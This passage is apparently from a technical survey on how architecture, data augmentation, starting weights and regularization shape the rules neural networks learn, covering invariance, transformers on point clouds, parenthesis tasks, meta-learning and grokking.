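Lyle and colleagues confirmed in early experiments that invariance learned from examples weakens on unfamiliar data. They trained simple, fully connected networks on either handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing, with every image rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. As the network trained on digits became more invariant to rotations of digits, it became less invariant to rotations of clothing. Networks with different random seeds also differed more from one another on the unfamiliar images.

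Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, also looked inside the networks, measuring how far a network's response to each rotated image was from its average response over all eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. Ten ordinary convolutional networks trained with rotated digits, and ten with rotation symmetry built in, all reached over 98% accuracy.

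On unfamiliar images, the last hidden layer's features were far more invariant in the augmented networks than in untrained ones, and not much less invariant than in the networks with built-in invariance. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that trained invariance carries over mildly to new data. At the output, the networks with built-in invariance were more invariant than the augmented ones, but the untrained networks were the most invariant, probably because they produced almost the same output for every image. A low invariance error therefore means little unless the network is also accurate.

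Kvinge and colleagues trained four kinds of network on overhead images of ships, starting either from random weights or from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in which most objects are upright. The networks that started from random weights learned hidden features that were more invariant to rotation. The result was less clear with other distance measures, so this is only weak evidence that earlier training on upright objects hinders learning rotation invariance.

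Researchers disagree about which layers of a network augmentation changes. Kvinge and colleagues found that the equivariance of the convolutional layers hardly improved during training, and concluded that the invariance arises in the final layers. Bruintjes and colleagues also saw no clear effect on the early and middle layers when they added rotations to a digit task. But when they trained on randomly cropped photographs, which in effect shifts the images, the middle and late layers became more equivariant to shifts. Smaller networks learned more of this equivariance than larger ones, perhaps because they had less capacity to store each position separately.

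Part of the disagreement comes from the studies using different measures. Kvinge and colleagues tested whether rotating an image rotates each map of activations in place, so their measure would miss a layer that keeps track of rotation in some other form. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) count a layer as equivariant if any linear map connects its activations before and after the image is changed. They trained an 18-layer image network with and without augmentation by small rotations, shifts and changes in size. In the deepest layer, augmentation raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 and the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41, where 1 would be perfect. Augmentation therefore changed the internal representation but left the layer well short of full invariance.

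In a harder test, Perin and Deny trained networks on digits in eight orientations but withheld the upright pose of one digit, say 5. A network that had learned from the other nine digits that rotation doesn't change a digit's identity should have recognised an upright 5. Fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks all did much worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test images, and training for more than a thousand passes through the data did not help.

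The networks did better on the missing pose when the researchers used more angles, spaced closer together. Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of very wide networks, in which a network's prediction depends on how similar the new input is to each training input. An upright 5 gets the right label if slightly tilted 5s resemble it closely and other digits do not. Smaller gaps between angles make the nearest tilted 5 more similar to the upright one, so the network succeeds without learning a general rule about rotation. Perin and Deny conclude that standard networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built into their architecture. Their experiments used ordinary random starting weights, so they leave open whether starting weights tuned on related tasks could supply such a mechanism.

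Developers who need a guarantee that the output is invariant can still average a trained network's predictions over transformed inputs at test time. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), augmentation during training alone failed to reach a target that an equivariant model reached. Adding test-time averaging closed the gap, because the two methods then performed the same computation. This equivalence doesn't extend to architectures whose internal layers are equivariant, since averaging the predictions doesn't change the internal layers. Averaging during training can also make the network worse on single inputs. When Lyle and colleagues trained a network on averages over a few sampled rotations, the averaged prediction became more accurate while the loss on single images rose.

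### Whether built-in symmetry still helps at scale

Many researchers expected built-in symmetry to matter less as data and computing power grew, since a large enough network could learn the symmetry. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, seemed to support this view. Its developers replaced the equivariance built into its predecessor's architecture with augmentation.

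*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested the expectation on a physics problem. In each simulated scene, 3 to 10 rigid objects fall and collide. The network sees their surfaces at two moments and predicts their positions at a third. If someone rotates, shifts or reflects the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, the correct prediction changes in the same way. Brehmer and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one that has this equivariance built in, using between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations to train each model.

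The equivariant transformer's loss was about half the standard one's at every budget. For the best model at a budget of C operations, the fitted curves were

standard: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

At 10¹⁸ operations, these give losses of about 0.0000155 and 0.0000079. By the same formula, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. Extrapolated, the curves meet near 10²⁷ operations, which is far outside the tested range, and the exponents are too uncertain to show whether they would meet at all.

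The equivariant model's advantage may be smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, but their equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently, and two models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time. That difference could cancel most of a thirteenfold advantage until someone writes faster code.

With the budget fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, the equivariant model's lead grew as the researchers reduced the number of distinct examples. Augmentation closed this gap when the standard transformer passed through the data thousands of times and saw each example in new positions on each pass, but it made no difference with a single pass through a large dataset. Augmentation can therefore replace missing data, but in this experiment it didn't make up for the equivariant model's more efficient use of computation.

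Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and the forces on atoms. Loss fell as a power of computation, and architectures with more detailed built-in symmetry had larger exponents. As an illustration, a hundredfold increase in computation cuts the loss by a factor of 2.5 if the exponent is 0.2, and by a factor of 4 if it is 0.3. Averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over rotations improved its results by a constant factor but did not change the exponent. Adding a loss term on rotated copies did not give the same benefits as an equivariant architecture.

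Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used networks that pass messages between neighbouring atoms, so the different exponents could be due to the architectures as well as the tasks. In both studies, the built-in symmetry still helped at the largest scale tested, though that scale was far smaller than a modern language model's.

Even on molecules, a model with built-in symmetry is not always more accurate than one trained with data augmentation. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compares the two approaches within a single architecture on QM9, a dataset of small molecules. The equivariant version improved faster as the dataset grew, but the augmented version was sometimes more accurate when data were scarce. If augmentation were just a slower way to learn the symmetry, one would expect the opposite.

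Augmentation has other effects that could explain this. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) compared networks trained on randomly mirrored images with networks exactly invariant to mirroring. Augmentation could help more than exact invariance, especially on small and medium-sized datasets. It also made the gradients noisier, which led training to flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. A gain in accuracy from augmentation is therefore not evidence that the network has become invariant.

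### Which symmetries a transformer learns easily

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (October 2026), Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues asked which invariances a transformer can learn from a limited number of transformed examples. They trained a small two-layer transformer with about 51,000 weights to classify point clouds, which are lists of three-dimensional coordinates sampled from an object's surface. Each point was one token, the unit of input that a transformer processes. The architecture ignored the order of the points but had no built-in invariance to rotation, shifts or scaling.

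To measure invariance, they compared the network's class probabilities for an object x with its probabilities for transformed copies:

invariance error = average over objects and transformations of KL(f(x)‖f(gx)).

If the network gives "chair" 90% and "table" 10% for an upright chair, but 60% and 40% for the same chair on its side, that pair contributes about 0.23 to the error. The predicted class is still correct, so accuracy wouldn't reflect the change. The researchers also required high accuracy, because a network that barely responds to its input would have a low error too. They used the error only as a measurement, and training rewarded the network only for correct labels.

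They tested nine groups, which fell into three families:

| Family | Groups | How well the transformer learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Basic angle-preserving | shifts; changes of size; rotations; rotations with reflections | high accuracy and low invariance error, often from few transformed copies |
| Combined angle-preserving | rotations with shifts; rotations with shifts and changes of size | easy on simple shapes, harder on everyday objects |
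| Angle-changing | volume-preserving linear maps; all invertible linear maps; these maps with shifts | many more copies needed, and worse results even then |

Stretching a table far enough could make it look like another piece of furniture, and then no network could be expected to label it correctly. So the researchers also used five shapes that differ in ways stretching can't change, such as a sphere, a ring and two linked rings. The transformer still had trouble with the angle-changing groups, so ambiguous labels can't be the whole explanation.

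The size of the groups may explain part of the ordering. A shift or a rotation takes three numbers to specify, and a change of size takes one. The combined groups take six or seven, and the angle-changing groups take eight, nine or twelve. A fixed number of random copies covers a larger group more thinly. Santos-Escriche and colleagues give this as one reason combinations are harder, along with the need for the same layers to meet several requirements at once. Small errors can also add up, because a trained network ignores rotations and shifts only approximately. A function that ignored both exactly would also ignore any combination of them. But group size can't explain the whole ordering, because rotations of everyday objects needed more copies than shifts, and both take three numbers.

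A comparison between architectures gives clearer evidence. The researchers restricted the training transformations and then tested larger ones:

| Transformation | Range in training | Range in the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with or without reflection | 0 to 90 degrees | 90 to 180 degrees |
| Shift | 0 to 1.5 units | 1.5 to 3 units |
| Change of size | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

A rotation of 150 degrees is the same as two rotations of 75 degrees, so if rotating any input by up to 90 degrees leaves a network's output unchanged, larger rotations will too. If this holds only for objects in the trained range of poses, the network might fail on larger rotations. Testing on the larger range can distinguish the two cases.

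The transformer remained largely invariant on the larger transformations, though shifts were the hardest. Two other networks of about the same size had the same training data. DeepSets, which processes each point separately and then adds up the results, did little better than chance on the larger shifts and was the worst overall. PointNet adds modules that can learn to turn an object to a standard orientation. It was only slightly more accurate than the transformer on rotations, and it had a much larger invariance error on shifts. Since all three networks had the same labels and transformations, the differences must come from their designs.

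### How attention can ignore a rotation

Santos-Escriche and colleagues then looked for the computations responsible. In a transformer's attention step, each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. The weight that token x gives to token y depends on the score

xᵀBy,

where B is the product of two learned matrices and the superscript T turns x into a row so that the three can be multiplied. A constant factor doesn't matter here. A softmax then turns the scores for each token x into weights that add up to 1.

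If B is the identity matrix, the points x = (1, 0) and y = (1, 1) have a score of 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. Rotating both points by 90 degrees moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and the score is still 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1. With this B, no rotation or reflection changes the score of any pair of points, because the score depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, which rotations and reflections preserve.

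Now let B be diag(2, 1), the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. The score before the rotation is 2 × 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, and the score afterwards is 2 × 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1. The rotation changes the score because B stretches one direction more than the other. To make the scores invariant to all rotations, training only has to make B act the same way in every direction.

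The condition for invariant attention weights is a little weaker, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With a third point, z = (1, −1), and the same B = diag(2, 1), x gives a score of 2 to each of x, y and z before the rotation and 1 to each afterwards, so its attention weights stay at one third each. The weights that y gives do change, because its scores for x, y and z go from 2, 3 and 1 to 1, 3 and −1. Training can therefore find matrices that work well enough on the data without being exactly symmetric.

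The trained networks matched this description. After the transformer was trained with 16 rotated copies of each object, rotating a new object barely changed the attention weights, although the loss had no term for them.

Networks trained on shifted objects learned a different computation. Every point attended mostly to the same landmark point, and the attention output pointed roughly opposite to the points' own representations, as it would if the layer were subtracting the landmark's position. In one dimension, subtracting a landmark at 3 from points at 3 and 5 gives 0 and 2. After a shift of 10, the landmark is at 13 and the points are at 13 and 15, so the subtraction still gives 0 and 2. The subtraction relies on the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues built a simplified attention network without residual connections, it could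 not both ignore shifts and classify the shapes.

The architecture already removed much of the effect of changes in size. Transformers contain a normalization step that subtracts the mean of a token's values and divides by their spread, which turns both (2, 4) and (20, 40) into (−1, 1). The residual connection restores some information about size. Networks trained on rescaled objects produced attention outputs much larger than the residual values, so this information had little effect.

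These computations help explain why the transformer could handle larger rotations, although the image networks that Perin and Deny tested could not recognise a missing pose. The tokens in a point cloud are coordinates, so attention can compare them in a way that rotation doesn't affect. An image transformer's tokens are patches of pixels, and rotating the image rearranges the pixels within and between patches. The tests also differed, since Santos-Escriche and colleagues showed the network every class in the same range of poses.

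Training on outputs produced invariances inside these transformers, and the architecture determined which ones were easy to learn. Attention can easily compute products between points, which rotations leave unchanged, and residual connections make it easy to subtract a landmark, which cancels any shift in position. The researchers found no similar shortcut for stretching, which changes both an object's lengths and its angles.

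The internal symmetry still was not guaranteed to hold, unlike a built-in one. In a related experiment, the network had to predict the direction each part of a surface faces, so its outputs should have rotated with the object. Its learned matrices did not have the form that would ensure this on every input, although its activations came close on the test objects. The evidence for the mechanisms is also mostly observational. Santos-Escriche and colleagues showed that simplified networks can use these mechanisms and that full networks have the expected activation patterns, but they did not alter those patterns in a full network to see whether the invariance disappeared.

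## Whether architecture chooses among rules that fit equally well

In those experiments, architecture made some invariances easier to learn than others, but the tasks had a known right answer. In many tasks, several different rules fit the training data equally well. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built such a task from strings of parentheses to see which rule different networks would learn.

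The networks had to label each string true or false. Write o(j) and c(j) for the number of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Under the counting rule, a string is true if the totals match:

o(n) = c(n).

The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to have an opening one before it, as in ordinary writing. This means that

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

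| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | true | true | training |
| `()((` | false | false | training |
| `())(` | true | false | test only |

The last string has two parentheses of each kind, but its first three symbols include two closing ones and only one opening one. The two rules agreed on all 200,000 different training strings and disagreed on all 1,000 test strings, so the share of test strings that a network labelled false showed which rule it was following. A network that counts scores 0%, and one that checks nesting scores 100%.

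Li and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer's attention can look back at all earlier symbols at once. All the networks had at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training. On the test strings, every LSTM scored above 60%, so none had learned to count. The transformers fell into two main groups, one near 0% and a smaller one near 90%. Of the 270 transformers, 66 (24.4%) followed the counting rule on every test string.

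The labels were the same, so the networks' design must account for much of the difference. The LSTMs were also larger, with about 250,000 weights against 53,000 to 153,000 for the transformers, so the networks differed in more than recurrence. But several earlier studies had also found that recurrent networks favour hierarchical rules.

### Depth and chance

The number of layers strongly influenced which rule a transformer learned. Of the 90 transformers at each depth, 61 with one layer counted perfectly, compared with none with two layers and five with three. No one-layer transformer learned the nesting rule. Two-layer transformers tended towards it, and three-layer ones varied widely, with 20 scoring below 10% and 13 scoring at least 90%. Transformers as a class therefore have no single preference between these rules.

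Li and colleagues trained each configuration with five random sets of starting weights and three random orders of the data. Changing either the weights or the order could move a network's score by more than 90 percentage points, and the two had similar effects overall.

A second task shows the role of chance more cleanly, because its 79 transformers had the same design and differed essentially only in their random seeds. They learned to turn English statements into questions. In training sentences such as "The cat will chase the dogs that can swim", the first auxiliary verb is also the main clause's auxiliary, so a rule that moves the first auxiliary to the front and a rule that moves the main one both give the right question. The rules differ on "The cat that can swim will sleep", where the first auxiliary is "can" but the main one is "will". The networks fell into two groups, one that mostly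 moved the first auxiliary and one that mostly moved the main one. Their architecture allowed both rules, and the seed determined which one each network learned.

Some networks used a different rule on the test strings from the one they used in training. Of the 30 one-layer transformers trained on parentheses without weight decay, 18 judged the test strings by their first symbol alone. That shortcut would mislabel half of the false strings in the training data, so these networks must have judged the training strings another way. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If they are right, a network can perform well on familiar inputs while an older rule still controls its behaviour on others.

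### Predicting the rule from inside the network

Developers would like to know which rule a network has learned before the network receives an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues looked for signs of the rule in the transformers' attention patterns on familiar strings. In some transformers, at least one attention head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer) separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions, which is exactly the distinction the nesting rule requires.

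Among the two- and three-layer transformers, 96% of those with such a head labelled most of the test strings false. But about a third of the networks that did this lacked the head, so its absence is a much less reliable guide to how a network labels the strings than its presence.

The researchers then tried to predict the behaviour of transformers they had not used to fit their predictors. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, where 0.5 is chance.

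| What the predictor used | Settings it had seen before | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Presence of a nesting-related head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Someone who had already trained many similar networks would do best to look at the settings and ignore the attention patterns. For an unfamiliar combination of settings, looking at the settings was hardly better than guessing, but the attention patterns were still useful.

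The patterns did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers forced every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols, networks with one kind of nesting-related head followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but networks with another, more common kind followed it more. The more common heads had been interfering with the rule, even though their presence predicted it. The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a developer who tested only on those strings would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered. In the question task, disabling the predictive heads barely changed behaviour.

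### Starting weights that stand in for architecture

An LSTM's preference for nesting comes from its design, but suitable starting weights might give another network the same preference. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) examined how far starting weights can make up for differences in architecture. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it learns a new one quickly, on 430 networks: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers.

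Their method, Meta-SGD, adjusts the starting weights θ and a separate learning rate for each weight, collected in α. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a few tasks, each with some training examples and some test examples.
2. For each task, take one step of gradient descent from the shared starting weights: θ′ = θ − α ⊙ (gradient of the training loss at θ). The symbol ⊙ means that each weight's gradient is multiplied by that weight's own learning rate.
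3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights θ′ on the task's test examples.
4. Change θ and α in the direction that would have made this loss lower.

After thousands of rounds, the researchers gave the network new tasks and let it take a single step on each.

The two-weight model shows how this can settle a choice that a task's own training data leave open. Suppose each task has one training example, (1, 1), with a target t that varies between tasks. Ordinary training from (0, 0) ends at (t/2, t/2). Suppose also that the test examples in every task show that only feature 1 matters. Meta-SGD can then learn a rate of 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so that a single step on a new task leads to (t, 0). The new task's training example still doesn't show which feature matters, and that information came from the test examples of earlier tasks. In a deeper network, starting weights can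 exclude a feature without special learning rates. If a feature acts through two weights multiplied together and both start at zero, each one's gradient is zero, so neither moves.

In the simplest experiment, the networks had to infer a concept, such as "red and square", from a few labelled examples drawn from 16 possible objects. With five examples, many concepts fit, and networks trained from random weights reached between 64% and 73% accuracy, depending on the architecture and on how the researchers represented the objects. After meta-training, accuracy was higher and varied less, from 82% to 86%.

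A harder experiment used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. A network saw five examples of each of 20 unfamiliar characters and then had to identify new examples, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-trained on 30 alphabets | Meta-trained on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
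| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

Convolutional networks began with a large advantage because they apply the same filters across an image. Meta-learning on all the alphabets reduced their lead over the transformers from 62 percentage points to about 5. LSTMs improved but remained far behind, so starting weights did not close the gap for every architecture.

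When meta-training used only the 12 ancient alphabets, the transformers lost 34 points and the convolutional networks lost only 5. The transformers dropped because the ancient alphabets prepared them poorly for the new ones, not because there were too few. Meta-training on just five European alphabets gave them the same 89.6% as the full set. The convolutional networks depended less on how well the earlier alphabets prepared them because part of what they needed was already in their design.

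Bencomo and colleagues used modular arithmetic to increase the distance between tasks further. The networks had to learn a whole function from noisy examples: the remainder when a number from 0 to 99 is divided by some fixed number, the modulus. Networks meta-trained on odd moduli up to 40 had mean squared errors of about 0.8 to 2.5 on the even moduli in between, compared with 5 to 35 for networks trained for ten steps from random weights.

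Every architecture failed when meta-trained on moduli from 1 to 20 and tested on moduli from 21 to 40, with errors above 50. The meta-learned networks did worse than networks trained for ten steps from random weights. When LSTMs read the numbers in binary and had an example for every number from 0 to 99, the error was 113 for the meta-learned LSTM and 22 for the one that started from random weights. One meta-learned LSTM kept producing curves that resembled those of the moduli it had trained on, although the new examples clearly indicated a different function.

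Starting weights can therefore largely replace architecture when new tasks resemble earlier ones, though not entirely, as the LSTMs' handwriting results show. They can do so much less when new tasks differ. Some of the effect the experiment attributes to starting weights also comes from the learning rates, because Meta-SGD adjusts both together. A language model is pretrained on far more varied data than a few alphabets, so many more new tasks may resemble what it already knows.

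### One repeated step or a separate solution for each length

More recent work helps explain why recurrent networks prefer some rules. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, studied state tracking, or keeping a record up to date as changes arrive. One task was to add up a sequence of numbers and give the remainder after dividing the total by a fixed number. When the fixed number is 2 and the sequence contains only 0s and 1s, this is the parity task, which asks whether the number of 1s is odd.

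A network could learn to tell whether a sequence has an odd or even number of 1s by flipping a stored bit whenever it reads a 1. It could also learn a separate solution for each sequence length, such as one for five symbols and another for six. Both approaches fit the training data, but only the first works on longer sequences. A recurrent network has to keep everything it will need later in its current memory, which favors updating a running answer, whereas a transformer can go back to the whole sequence each time.

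The researchers looked for the smallest number of training sequences with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. They also varied the feedback. Some networks learned from the final answer alone, some had to write out the running totals after reading the whole sequence, and some had to give each total as they read the corresponding number. For the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and division by 5, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0, so the final answer is 0. The table shows the results for parity with sequences of up to ten symbols.

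| Feedback | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 549 sequences | 21 sequences |
| Running totals after the whole sequence | 198 | 692 |
| Running total at each symbol | 313 | 4 |

The LSTM needed far less data in two of the three cases and more in the third. Writing out the totals afterwards suits a transformer, which can look back at the sequence and at the totals it has already written, while an LSTM has to reconstruct them from a limited memory. Changing the form of the feedback therefore switched which architecture needed less data, even though the correct totals were the same.

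To find out whether networks reused one solution, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared learning each length separately with learning all the lengths together:

κ = (sum of the examples needed for each length on its own) / (examples needed for all lengths at once).

Suppose three lengths need 100 examples each when learned separately. If one network can learn all three from 100 examples in total, κ is 3, and learning one length has helped with the others. If it needs 600, κ is 0.5, and the lengths have interfered with one another. For remainders on division by 5, transformers never had a κ much above 1. With the totals written out afterwards, the kind of feedback that suited them best, κ was 0.28, so joint training took about 3.6 times as much data as training a separate network for each length. LSTMs had values well above 1 with the other two kinds of feedback. The networks with high values were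 also the ones that could handle sequences longer than any in training.

Carrying a running state doesn't guarantee better generalization. Mamba is a newer design that also carries a state from one step to the next. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), a transformer and a Mamba model with the same number of weights both learned the training distribution of a comparison task. The transformer generalized to examples of a different kind, but Mamba's accuracy on them stayed near zero. Mamba may be a poor guide to recurrent networks in general, since Ebrahimi and colleagues found that it shared much less between lengths than an LSTM did. Still, the result shows that a design that suits one task can be a handicap on another.

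### Whether one architecture can suit every task

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how specific such advantages are by adjusting one small part of the transformer, its activation functions. These are fixed curves that a network applies to the values inside it, and without them much of the network would reduce to a linear model. The researchers replaced the standard curves with adjustable ones made of straight segments and tuned them on one task. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch, either on the same task or on another.

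The tuned curves helped a great deal on simple algorithmic tasks; for example, networks learned to add four-digit numbers two to three times faster. On some tasks, the results of standard transformers had varied widely with the random seed, and the tuned curves removed this variation. This would be expected if the standard design left several solutions about equally easy to reach and the new one favoured the right solution.

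Few of these benefits carried over to other tasks, except between closely related ones, such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order. Many of the tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they were not tuned for. The improvements on ordinary text and computer code were much smaller, but they transferred well between datasets.

Training data can also shape an architecture. In one experiment, researchers wanted networks to copy sequences longer than those in training. They tuned the curves on sequences of up to 15 symbols but trained the weights only on sequences of up to 10. New networks with these curves did better on long sequences, though they didn't fully solve the problem. The curves were part of the new networks' architecture, but they contained information from longer examples than the networks' weights were ever trained on.

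In the follow-up *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models on seven datasets of text, code and mathematics questions. Curves tuned on a dataset improved results on that dataset in every case. Curves tuned on English usually worked well for code, but those tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on both English and code. Only 128 numbers passed from the tuning stage to the new models, so a very small design change was enough to make a kind of data easier or harder to learn.

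To test whether the curves reflected only simple statistics such as word frequencies, the researchers tuned some on text with its words scrambled, and those worked very poorly. In another test, they left nearly all of a small model's weights at their random starting values and trained only the parts that convert words into numbers and back. Accuracy on a set of mathematics questions was 22.3% with the standard curves and 39.5% with the tuned ones. The tuned curves had made useful computations more common in the random network before any training.

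These models had between 40 million and 120 million weights, far fewer than leading language models. Teney and colleagues leave open whether the benefits would persist in larger models. They measured how well the models predicted text and answered questions, but not how the models behaved towards users.

### From rules and skills to values

All the experiments on architecture described so far measure which rule a network follows or how quickly it picks up a skill. None shows whether a recurrent language model would become more honest than a transformer, or less inclined to seek reward, after the same training. Few controlled experiments compare such dispositions across architectures.

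Studies that compare families of language models don't fill this gap. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests whether a misalignment direction found in one family's activations also works in another. Directions from Gemma and Qwen could suppress misalignment in other families, while those from Llama transferred poorly. The study describes these families as different architectures, but they also differ in their pretraining data and later training. The reward models that inherited different values from Llama and Gemma differed in these ways too.

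*Safin-1* (2026) holds the training constant but varies only where the results of safety training are stored, which is narrower than varying the architecture. It compares a persistent state inside the model with a small adapter added to its weights. The average success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, was 1.49 percentage points lower with the state than with the adapter in a model with 4 billion weights, and 0.23 points lower in one with 35 billion. The models with the state also refused fewer harmless requests. The differences in jailbreak resistance are small, and they concern where a model stores a disposition after pretraining, not which disposition its architecture favours.

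Developers can also use a network's structure to isolate knowledge, which is different from fixing a disposition. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers at the company AE Studio working with Anthropic, describes a way to do this during pretraining. The method adds a small module to each layer of a transformer for each sensitive subject, such as virology. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules always learn from it, but the general weights learn only some of the time. Deleting the modules afterwards removes much of the model's knowledge of virology. In models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights, the effect was close to that of leaving the virology text out of pretraining.

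This limits what a model can do, but it does not determine how the model will use the knowledge it still has. Two models that know the same virology could differ in their willingness to help someone misuse it. The method also relies on texts being labeled by subject. Honesty matters in every subject, so a developer has no separate body of text to send to an honesty module. Anthropic acknowledges that even when the target is knowledge, some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

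*Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a more direct attempt to give a disposition its own place in the network, using a single bit that switches safe behaviour on or off. The architecture provides the bit, but training on contrasting examples of safe and unsafe responses determines what it controls. According to the paper, the same procedure with different examples could produce a switch between English and Chinese, or between two programming languages.

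## Whether regularization and initial scale change the rule that is learned

Networks with the same architecture, data and labels can also learn different rules if their weights start at different sizes or shrink at different rates. The clearest evidence comes from *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples and much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small transformers learning arithmetic.

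### From memorizing sums to computing them

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. Every training step used the same 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network soon got all of these right. It did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 steps into training, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

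By taking the finished network apart, the researchers found that it adds by rotating. It turns each number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns, which leaves the angle's cosine and sine unchanged, so angles suit a task about remainders. The next layers combine the two numbers' angles using identities from school trigonometry:

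cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The network then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

A single value of k would give some wrong answers almost the same score as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which makes the angle nearly a full turn. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score about 1.4.

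Unlike a table of memorized sums, this calculation works for every pair, including unseen ones. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, but it improved slightly when they removed all the others instead. So the rule inside the network had changed, even though the network was already perfectly accurate on the training pairs.

Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the rotation circuit grew steadily while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the remaining memorized answers. Without regularization, their networks did not grok.

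Other networks solve related tasks in similar ways. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that learned to multiply modulo 113 by turning multiplication into addition. For example, dividing 3² by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and dividing 3³ by 7 leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, one can therefore add the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 12. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that different training settings can produce different circuits even for the same addition task.

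### Why weight decay can favour the general rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the change as a competition between two circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The usual classification loss keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in its correct answers, so training raises the scores of those answers. Higher scores usually require larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. The circuit that produces high scores from small weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one, therefore strengthens while the other weakens.

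A memorizing circuit has to store something for each example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows, while a general circuit needs the same weights however many examples there are. Suppose memorizing adds 1 to the squared size of the weights for every example, and the general circuit adds 500 in total. Memorizing then adds less than the general circuit for 300 examples and more for 3,000. Grokking also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn than the memorizing one, since otherwise generalization would not be delayed. In a simulation with both circuits built in, the delay disappeared when they grew at the same speed.

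This explanation predicts that a network that has learned the general rule should return to memorizing if it continues training on a small enough part of its data, because memorizing so few examples takes smaller weights than the rule does. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. The network lost its accuracy on unseen inputs even though it saw no new examples or labels. On a dataset of intermediate size, where memorizing and the general rule needed weights of about the same size, a network reached only 83% accuracy on unseen inputs. Favouring small weights therefore favours the general rule only when there are enough examples that memorizing them would take larger weights.

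### Lazy and rich training

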